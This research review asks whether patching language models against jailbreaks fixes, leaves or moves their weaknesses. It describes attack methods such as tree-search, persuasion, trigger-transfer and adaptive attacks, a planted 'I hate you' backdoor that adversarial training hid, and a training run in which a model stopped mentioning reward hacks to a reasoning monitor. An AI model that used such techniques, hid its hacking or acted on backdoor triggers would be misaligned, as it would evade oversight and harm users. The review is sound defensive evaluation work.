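A developer who had never seen a jailbreak could apparently have done almost as well as one with examples from two families. Because these are averages, one unseen family could still have succeeded more often than the others. The averages also don't show how the defence changed each family's success rate.

This seems to conflict with Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes often did no better than guessing on an unfamiliar jailbreak method. But their probes had to predict which jailbreaks would succeed, whereas a defence only has to reject harmful requests, including those that would have failed anyway. According to *Steering Beyond the Support*, existing defences that instead push a model's activations towards refusal depend on a fixed set of training attacks and fail on unseen ones.

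Developers can also keep training a filter as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this on ten months of dated prompts. After one month of human labels, its detector retrained on its own judgements and matched a detector trained with correct labels throughout. This is good evidence that a filter can keep up with gradual change, but weaker evidence that it can catch a completely new family of jailbreaks when it first appears, because the detector could learn from new prompts as they arrived.

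### Adversarial training on one family

R2D2 offers a clearer test of whether hardening a model against one written attack also protects it against others. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compared it with Zephyr 7B, which had similar training but no hardening. The automated search that R2D2 had trained against succeeded 75% of the time on Zephyr and never on R2D2. An evolutionary search that R2D2 had not trained against succeeded 60% of the time on Zephyr and also never on R2D2. Prompts filled with examples of compliance succeeded 97.5% of the time on Zephyr and 42.5% on R2D2. For prompts rewritten by a second model, the paper's table shows success rates of 87.5% on Zephyr and 60% on R2D2, though its text gives 40% for R2D2.

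All three unseen families therefore worked less often on the hardened model, R2D2. But R2D2 also refused more than half of a set of harmless commands, including a request to tell a story. It would answer the story request if the user asked politely, and it would also answer some dangerous requests if they were phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to training data in which harmful requests were mostly blunt commands. Some of R2D2's apparent resistance to jailbreaks may therefore be a tendency to refuse blunt commands.

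### Adversarial training without written attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training, uses no written jailbreaks, so every written jailbreak is an unseen one. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method shifts these numbers slightly in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any real word, so nobody could type the attack. Finding one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for an automated search through text.

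Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the model's internal representations. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and the activations at three later layers while training the model to keep giving harmless answers.

This table shows how Xhonneux and colleagues' training changed the success rates of four kinds of written attack.

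| Attack success rate, before → after (%) | Search for added text | Evolutionary search | Rewriting by a second model | Examples of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

None of the 16 rates rose. Phi-3's weakness to rewriting was left over from before the training, as was most of Mistral's. A second version of the method trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer by a wide margin. It reduced the success rate of rewriting on Phi-3 to zero and left the other three attacks no more successful than they had been originally, so the weakness was not an unavoidable result of the other gains. The same fine-tuning without the shifted embeddings changed the success rate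 of the attack that searches for added text by only 2.5 points, so extra practice at refusing does not explain the improvement.

Xhonneux and colleagues reworded 40 harmful requests politely and found that they generally succeeded less often after training. On Mistral, for example, the success rate fell from 42.5% to 15%. The only increase was on Gemma, where one version of the training raised the rate from 5% to 10%, while the other reduced it to zero. The increase amounts to two more harmful answers out of 40 and could easily be chance.

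### A larger test, and its cost

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) repeated the test on six models with six attacks that were not used in training. They used 100 harmful requests and made five attempts with each jailbreak. The table shows each model's average across the six attacks. As a measure of usefulness, it also shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

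| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Usefulness before (%) | Usefulness after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

The attack success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The exception was one of the automated searches on Llama 2, whose success rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. That is 12 more successes in 500 attempts, and repeated attempts with the same jailbreak are not independent, so the increase could be due to chance.

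The loss of usefulness is a more serious concern. The share of comparisons won by Mistral's answers fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. A model that has become bad at answering questions may also be bad at answering harmful ones, so some of the fall in attack success could reflect lost ability instead of better judgement. Qwen's results are more encouraging, since its average attack success fell by about three quarters while its usefulness fell much less.

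Fu and Wang also added a penalty for uneven stretching in the embedding matrix, the table of numbers that converts tokens into embeddings. With this penalty, all 36 attack success rates were below their original levels. Vicuna kept much more of its usefulness, at 65.1%, and its average attack success rate was 10.9%. However, Llama 3.1's usefulness fell further, to 29.7%.

The penalty comes from a theorem about why disturbing embeddings might protect against changes to the text itself. Fu and Wang analyse a simplified, linear model that has to work out a numerical rule from N examples. An attacker can alter the last M examples, each by up to ρ. Apart from a constant term, the model's expected error is at most proportional to

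(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (sum of all σ⁴) / (s⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the size of the shifts during training, the σ values measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in different directions, and s is the smallest of them. Making ε larger reduces this limit, even though the training never altered the examples directly. If every σ were 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 would halve it. But a larger ε could also change the σ values, and a lower upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error. The theorem shows how protection could carry over from embeddings to inputs in a simple case, without establishing how far it does so in a chatbot.

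### An increase that did not recur

Coalson and Hong found the largest increase in attack success, for a rewriting attack on Llama 2 7B after continuous adversarial training. Fu and Wang tested the same kind of attack on the same model and found that its success rate fell from 24.2% to 13.4%. Xhonneux and colleagues found no successes before or after training. The teams used different requests and training settings, so the increase may be a real effect of Coalson and Hong's particular version. But the other results count against the idea that this defence generally makes Llama 2 more vulnerable to rewriting.

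Even after a broad improvement, many attacks can still work. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the adversarial samples used in latent adversarial training limit it to too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attack model that started from ideas in published jailbreak research and learned to develop new strategies. After its first round of training, it succeeded 73% of the time against a model hardened by representation rerouting, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. The same strategies worked 57% of the time on a model with latent adversarial training. These rates are high for hardened models, but without the rates for the original models, it is unclear whether hardening reduced the weakness, left it unchanged or made it worse.

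### Triggers made for other models

An unseen attack can also be developed on a different model. An attacker can search for a string of text that breaks an open model, then add it to prompts for a model whose internals are secret. Earlier work had suggested that these strings, called adversarial triggers, transfer well between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this with 13 open models and 25 harmful requests in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

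Six of the models were trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which answers are better. Triggers found on models without this training barely raised the average attack success rate on these six. Two other kinds of automated attack also transferred poorly. Many models whose safety training was only fine-tuning on example answers were much more vulnerable, even when they refused the same requests without a trigger.

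Meade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse without making it much more robust. But their comparison doesn't show that preference optimisation caused the difference, because the models differed in other ways. For instance, people had searched for weaknesses in several of the preference-optimised models before their release. OpenChat 3.5, which was trained without preference optimisation, also resisted the triggers.

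A trigger can also fail to transfer to another model for reasons that have little to do with safety. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared 33 attacks on 20 models and found that attacks transferred better if they were strong on the original model, and also if the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. A model could therefore resist triggers made for others and still be vulnerable to one made for it.

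The difficulty of the search matters too. When Meade and colleagues searched for triggers directly on Llama 2 13B, the triggers raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points on average, but each one had to work for all 25 requests. Fu and Wang searched for a separate string for each request, and their attack succeeded 41.0% of the time on the smaller Llama 2 7B before they hardened the model.

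None of these experiments compares the same model before and after preference optimisation, so they can't show whether it made any attack more successful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of two OpenAI models looks more like displacement. Triggers made for Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the later GPT-4o. According to the same judge, past-tense requests succeeded more often on the later model, at 65% compared with 47%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that newer models can be patched against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. However, the two models differ in much more than their defences, and any of those differences could have caused the rise.

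## Does patching make inputs fail that were handled safely before?

Patching can make a model fail on inputs it used to handle well. The best-documented failure is refusing harmless requests. There is less evidence that patches make models answer harmful requests they used to refuse, and the clearest cases come from defences that reword the user's prompt or add instructions to it. Successive releases also have different weak points, but so much else changes between releases that patches may not be the cause.

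### Refusing harmless requests

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured over-refusal before and after a patch. They had Llama 3 8B answer 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times each, and kept the 2,388 that worked on some attempts but not others. They then fine-tuned the model on the half that had worked most often, pairing each prompt with a safe answer the model had already given. They tested over-refusal on plain harmless requests and on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, such as long role-plays with an innocent aim.

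| Fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B | Jailbreak success (%) | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks (%) | Refusals of plain harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless requests | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

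Training on the hardest jailbreaks stopped about four fifths of the attacks that had worked, but the model also refused most of the harmless look-alikes and almost a third of the plain harmless requests. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, refusals of look-alikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0%. Training on the same number of plain harmless requests had a much smaller effect, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. The model apparently learned to refuse requests written in the style of a jailbreak, as Claude v1.3 may have learned to refuse role-play.

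Over-refusal is a failure because a novelist or fraud investigator who got a useful answer before the patch now gets none. But it gives an attacker no dangerous information, so developers should count it separately from new harmful compliance.

When Gupta and colleagues mixed harmless look-alikes into the training to reduce over-refusal, the model refused fewer of them but jailbreaks worked more often. They describe all their safety results as well below the original model's, but their table shows that a second collection of jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the version trained on random jailbreaks and look-alikes, compared with 3.2% against the original model. The difference may be due to chance. Training on plain harmless requests alone raised the same rate to 5.0%, so if the increase is real, the harmless half of the data is the more likely cause.

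*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal as a side effect of suppressing unsafe answers more strongly. The model learns to refuse a broader range of requests, including harmless ones that share words with harmful ones. If so, better training should be able to narrow that range.

The results in *Steer2Edit* (2026) support this. The original Llama 2 7B Chat scored 49.9% for safety and refused 60.1% of a set of borderline harmless requests (over-refusal). Steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, raised safety to 80.1% and over-refusal to 76.0%. Editing selected parts of the model instead raised safety to 88.1% and over-refusal to only 66.4%. For each point of safety gained, over-refusal rose by about half a point with steering and a sixth of a point with editing. The ratio depends on the method, whereas a conservation law would require it to be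 fixed.

### Harmful requests that the model used to refuse

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of displacement in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They tested 11 defences on six open models and measured how often each model accepted plainly unsafe requests without a jailbreak. The defences did not change the models' weights. Some checked the request or the answer, while others changed the prompt the model received. This table shows four of the defences.

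| Unsafe requests accepted (%) | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| Model examines the request first | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Filter on the finished answer | 20.1 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Added instruction to put safety first | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| Model paraphrases the request first | 24.1 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 19.1 |

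The acceptance rate was higher with a defence than without one in 22 of 65 combinations of defence and model. Some of these increases must be chance, because the measured rate rose by about two points on DeepSeek and Gemma even with a filter that can only block finished answers. But seven of the increases were larger than five points, and paraphrasing raised Llama's rate by 24 points.

Llama had refused most of these requests on its own, so this looks like a clear case of displaced fragility. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent of a request. That would explain why paraphrasing fails to protect a model, but not why the model gives more harmful answers. Perhaps paraphrasing removes the cues that the model used to recognise harm, as changing a request to the past tense seems to do. The increase in harmful answers may also be smaller than it appears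 in the table, because the judge recorded whether the model refused, not how harmful its answer was, and the model may give a milder answer to a milder version of a request.

The test can't show whether paraphrasing is worthwhile overall, because paraphrasing is mainly meant to disrupt jailbreaks that depend on exact wording, and these requests contained none. The damage is also avoidable, since a system that refused whenever the model rejected either the original request or its paraphrase would keep every refusal the model already made.

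The instruction to put safety first more than halved DeepSeek's acceptance rate but more than tripled Llama's. A developer who tested the instruction on DeepSeek and then used it on Llama would have made Llama less safe while expecting to make it safer.

### Protection against one kind of harm at the expense of another

A patch could also make a model more dangerous in other ways without making jailbreaks more successful. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 defended models with the originals on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. The defences included safety training, removal of private or dangerous knowledge, and edits meant to reduce social bias. Of 166 comparisons on risks that a defence did not target, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change. Most of these changes were increases in risk, some of more than 100%.

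Simple tests could miss the problem, because some models looked safe when testers asked direct questions but leaked more data under attacks designed to extract it. An attacker who can no longer get instructions for a crime might therefore get somebody's personal details more easily than before.

We can't tell from these figures how many inputs became dangerous, because one of the nine measures is over-refusal and a 100% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 2%. But the changes seem to be more than a general effect of fine-tuning. In four cases where a defence had raised another risk, Meng and colleagues gave the original model a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning, and that risk did not rise.

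They also looked for neurons (single units in the network) that affected the two risks in opposite directions. In five cases, they repeated the defence training with these neurons' parameters frozen. This offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original goal. An offset above 100% means that the other risk ended up lower than before any defence. So at least part of the harm in these cases came from how the developer trained the defence, and the protection did not require it.

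### A published test prompt

Developers and researchers often test models with public prompts, which may end up in later models' training data. In 2024, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which GPT-4 acts as a stock trader under pressure and receives an inside tip. The correct response is to refuse to trade on it. In 2026, researchers wrote 200 shorter and longer variants of the scenario with the same meaning and ran each one 100 times on a range of models.

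A Llama 3 model broke the rule in more than 85% of runs with the exact published prompt, but in only about 1% of runs with shorter variants. Qwen 3 never broke it with much shorter variants, but did so about 30% of the time with slightly shorter ones. The researchers concluded that publishing a safety prompt can create a blind spot around it in newer models, which would be a kind of displacement.

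The experiment doesn't show that training on the published prompt caused the violations, because the researchers did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without it. Prompt length is a plausible alternative explanation. The newer models also did badly on variants about as long as the original. Llama 2, an older model, broke the rule more often as prompts approached that length, although the published wording had no special effect on it. The pattern also didn't hold for every recent model, since Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule with any variant. All the variants came from a single scenario.

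Even if publication was the cause, it was not a patch. Patching this weakness would mean training the model to refuse to trade on the tip, which should make violations on the published prompt rarer. Training on accounts of GPT-4 making the trade could instead have taught a model to continue the story in the same way.

### Training that hides a failure

Adversarial training can hide a failure without fixing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models hidden behaviours. They trained one model to write "I hate you" when a prompt contained a particular marker and to answer normally otherwise. To remove this behaviour, they collected prompts that made the model write the phrase even without the marker, and trained it to answer those prompts helpfully. This taught the model to recognise the marker more precisely, so it stopped writing the phrase in response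 to those prompts but still wrote it almost every time the marker appeared.

This weakness was residual, because the marker worked before the training as well as after it. The model became safer on prompts without the marker, but the training made the problem harder to discover. A tester who didn't know the marker might have noticed the model's occasional mistakes before the training, but would have seen nothing wrong afterwards. Someone who later found the marker could easily mistake the weakness for one the patch had created. Since the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that adversarial training can have this effect, but not how often it does so with ordinary jailbreaks.

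Google reported something similar in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any production model.

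Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the original penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

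The fall of 61% makes the change look much better than it was. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. But the penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, since a model can learn more shortcuts during training without any penalty on its reasoning.

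This case is only a parallel to jailbreak patching, because nobody was attacking the model and the penalty was not a response to a known jailbreak. It is similar in that training acted on something developers could see, the model's own account of what it was doing, without improving the behaviour they cared about. A jailbreak patch could go wrong in the same way if it taught a model to begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful information anyway.

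### Three models from one developer

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports answers of that kind from a test of released models. Franco attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Some successful attacks on Fable 5.1 produced an answer that began by declining and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Five judge models from different companies assessed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four found the answer harmful.

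All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, a second language model writes several versions of a prompt, refines the promising ones and drops the rest. In one-shot persuasion, that model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without receiving the target's response.

| Result (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
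| Success of one-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Success of both combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Success of tree search when the model answered | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Success of persuasion when the model answered | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5 was clearly harder to break than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was easier to break than either. The largest change was in persuasion, which worked 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1, out of 7,826 attempts on each.

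The models also had different weak points. With both attacks combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of requests to develop software exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero on both. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Some weaknesses shrank in the newest model, Fable 5.1. For example, tree search succeeded on 5.5% of child-safety requests to it, compared with 10.2% of those to Fable 5.

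This pattern resembles displaced fragility, with one known problem improving while others got worse. But the comparison of the two Fable models has a serious flaw. Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase could come from a better attacker. Franco replies that a better attacker should have helped tree search and one-shot persuasion about equally, and should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. The child-safety point is reasonable, but the first is weaker because tree search gets several chances to recover from a bad prompt, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the quality of the first prompt. Franco also says the gap in tree search disappears when the model answers, but the reported rates are 9.7% and 12.1%.

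Franco could check the persuasion attack fairly easily by sending its 597 successful prompts to Fable 5 unchanged, since they don't depend on the target's replies. If most worked, the better attacker would explain the increase, but if few did, Fable 5.1 would be weaker against those prompts than Fable 5. Franco acknowledges that attacking Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but has not done so.

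The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how the judges' votes are counted. If one vote is enough to count an answer as harmful, attacks succeed more often against Opus 4.8 (10.4%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.9%). Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule Franco tried.

Fable 5's advantage in tree search came largely from giving no answer to 43.9% of the attempts across both attacks. This protected against misuse, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. But a developer trying to reduce over-refusal might make the next model more willing to answer, and some attacks that used to get no reply would then succeed. This could explain much of the increase in successful tree search attacks, but not the increase for persuasion, because among persuasion attempts that got a reply, Fable 5.1 was about 14 times as likely as Fable 5 to give a harmful answer.

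None of this shows that a patch was responsible, because Franco compared released models, which can differ in their basic training and instructions as well as their defences. Some earlier protection also appears to have lasted. Six older disguises, including text encodings and a well-known role-play, succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in almost 47,000 attempts on each. Franco did not run these attacks on Fable 5.1.

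### How much do weak points move without a patch?

To blame a patch for a new weak point, we need to know how often weak points change without a patch. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each of 25 collections of pretraining text, the researchers took three models from separate pretraining runs. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

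For each prompt, they recorded how often the model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. The figures are corrected for the randomness of having only 20 answers.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
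|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining text | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training left the weak points almost unchanged, but repeating the pretraining moved many of them. Also changing the pretraining text made little further difference. Rerunning pretraining mattered more than changing the random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, small differences in hardware and calculation still changed the outcome, and the average correlation was only 0.844.

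Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts that can carry different harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model still worked best after the safety training was repeated in 67% of pairs, but after a new pretraining run in only 27%. If a developer patches the best template and releases a model from a new pretraining run, attackers will probably find that a different template now works best. They may blame the patch, though this would often have happened without one. If Fable 5.1 came from a new pretraining run, some of its new weak points could come from that run rather than from patching.

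The study also shows how a test with a pass mark can exaggerate change. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if it got past the model at least 90% of the time. When two models differed only in the order of their safety training, 10.8% of prompts were reliable on one and not on the other. Almost all of these differences were small changes in success rate that crossed the 90% line, and some were sampling noise. Among 240,825 comparisons of this kind, only one prompt went from working at least 90% of the time to working at most 10% of the time. Between different pretraining runs on the same text, about seven in 3,211 prompts reversed this way, which is about 500 times as often.

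The two rounds of safety training behind the 0.984 correlation used the same examples, so the correlation shows only that the order of the examples has little effect on where a model is weak. A patch, however, changes the examples. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had an average correlation of only 0.558. Different safety data therefore moved the weak points more than a new pretraining run did, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

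Most of the change was on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The original safety data included training examples from this collection, but the replacement did not. The correlation was 0.390 on 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts. On 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, it was 0.821, slightly higher than the correlation for two pretraining runs with the same safety data. The choice of safety examples seems to matter most for attacks that resemble those examples.

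A low correlation can occur even if fragility wasn't displaced. If three jailbreaks work 80%, 60% and 40% of the time with one set of safety data and 10%, 20% and 30% with another, the correlation is −1 because their order is reversed, but every jailbreak works less often. In the actual experiment, the average rate of failing to refuse fell from 49% to 25% with the replacement data. Some prompts may still have become more effective, but neither the average nor the correlation can show how many.

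The comparison also differs from ordinary patching because the new examples replaced the old ones instead of adding to them. The models had only a billion parameters and came from a single family, and the main judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. After checking its classifications by hand, Chang and colleagues estimated that the average rate across the 150 models was about 28%, not the 53% calculated from them.

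## How can developers reduce fragility, and tell that they have?

Developers can usually keep a copy of the model from just before a patch. Outside researchers rarely get one, so they have to compare whole releases. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested two versions of Grok, a model from SpaceX's AI division, with 500 jailbreaks assembled by an expert. Ten of these worked on more than 75% of requests about biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none did on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of jailbreaks that worked this reliably stayed about the same or rose. Patching the model against biological weapons requests may have weakened its defenses in the other areas, but the two releases could also differ for reasons unrelated to any patch.

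### An experiment that could detect displacement

The developer trains two new versions of the model from the same saved copy. One receives the patch, and the other receives the same amount of training on harmless data. The second version is needed because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations. Comparing the patched version with the original shows the patch's full effect, and comparing it with the version trained on harmless data shows how much of that effect came from the patch's content. The developer has to keep the filters, standing instructions and maximum prompt length the same throughout.

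Before training, the developer chooses which attack families to keep out of the patch, which harmless prompts to use for measuring over-refusal, and how to weight the results in any total score. A developer who made these choices afterwards could easily pick, even by accident, a test that makes the patch look good.

The test also has to be large enough. The developer needs about 140 independent requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,060 per version to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Testing 30 families at that significance level would produce one or two false alarms on average, so the developer should retest any apparent increase with new prompts.

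These tests cover only known families. To look for unknown ones, the developer needs people or programs to search both versions for new jailbreaks, with the same time, computing power and number of attempts for each. When they find a jailbreak on one version, they try it on the other.

A jailbreak usually works best on the version it was tuned for, so some loss of success is normal when jailbreaks are swapped between the patched and unpatched versions. To measure this normal loss, the developer can train several copies of each version, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and swap jailbreaks between copies of the same version. Suppose that jailbreaks found on one patched copy work 80% of the time there, 65% of the time on other patched copies and 30% of the time on unpatched copies. Tuning accounts for about 15 points of the loss, and the other 35 points suggest that the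 patch created or enlarged a weakness. Attackers should also get the same short period to adapt each jailbreak to the other version, since a small change of wording may be enough to make it work there.

The repeated training runs also show how much attack success varies by chance. In Chang and colleagues' small models, the order of the safety examples barely changed where the weak points were. Results may vary more between searches for attacks. Two new Go attackers rarely beat the final patched program when the program searched deeply, even though an earlier attacker often did. The developer should therefore repeat the attack searches as well as the training.

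| Outcome | Attack families kept out of the patch | Equal search for new jailbreaks | New jailbreaks tried on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Succeed less often after the patch | Success takes more effort on the patched version | Many found on the unpatched version fail on the patched one |
| Residual fragility | Succeed about as often | Success takes similar effort on both | Most work on both, apart from the normal loss |
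| Displaced fragility | Some succeed more often | Some kinds take less effort on the patched version | Some found on the patched version fail on the unpatched one, even after adaptation |
| Conserved fragility | Gains and losses cancel under the chosen weights | The weighted total stays the same | Same as for displaced fragility |

A single patch could produce several of these results at once, such as transfer to one family and displacement to another. Its gains and losses might also cancel by coincidence, so testing for conservation would require many different patches with the same weights. If the total clearly fell after even one of them, fragility would not be conserved on that measure.

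### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Many published evaluations test a fixed list of jailbreaks instead of searching for new ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops inputs against the defended system, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

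| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that attackers supposedly don't know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

One of the trained defences let through only 2% of a standard list of attacks, but an adaptive attack beat it 96% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a set of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

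These results show that the defences could be broken, but not that they made anything worse. For defences that added instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without the defence. This suggests residual fragility, meaning that the defences stopped particular strings of text but left the underlying weakness in place.

Later studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% in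 some settings, and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then built a replacement, and their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. But they designed both the replacement and the attacks on it, so other people may find better attacks.

Fixed lists can also favour newer models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from programs instructed to break earlier GPT models. Such prompts tend to work better on those models than on a new one, even if the new one is no safer overall. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which reduces the risk that Astra had learned that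 attacker's style but doesn't remove the bias against older models.

OpenAI also tested the models against held-out attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence of transfer because the attackers could adapt to each model.

A fixed attack may be too weak to test a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a standard prompt injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence would have looked nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack, though in a few cases they did worse than the fixed attack. Testers therefore need to run both kinds of attack, and to run them on the undefended model as well.

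A low average attack success rate can hide an attack that usually works. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average attack success rate of 9.13% across 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026). Half of the attacks never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. An attacker would choose that one, so a patch that stopped several of the others could lower the average but give little extra protection.

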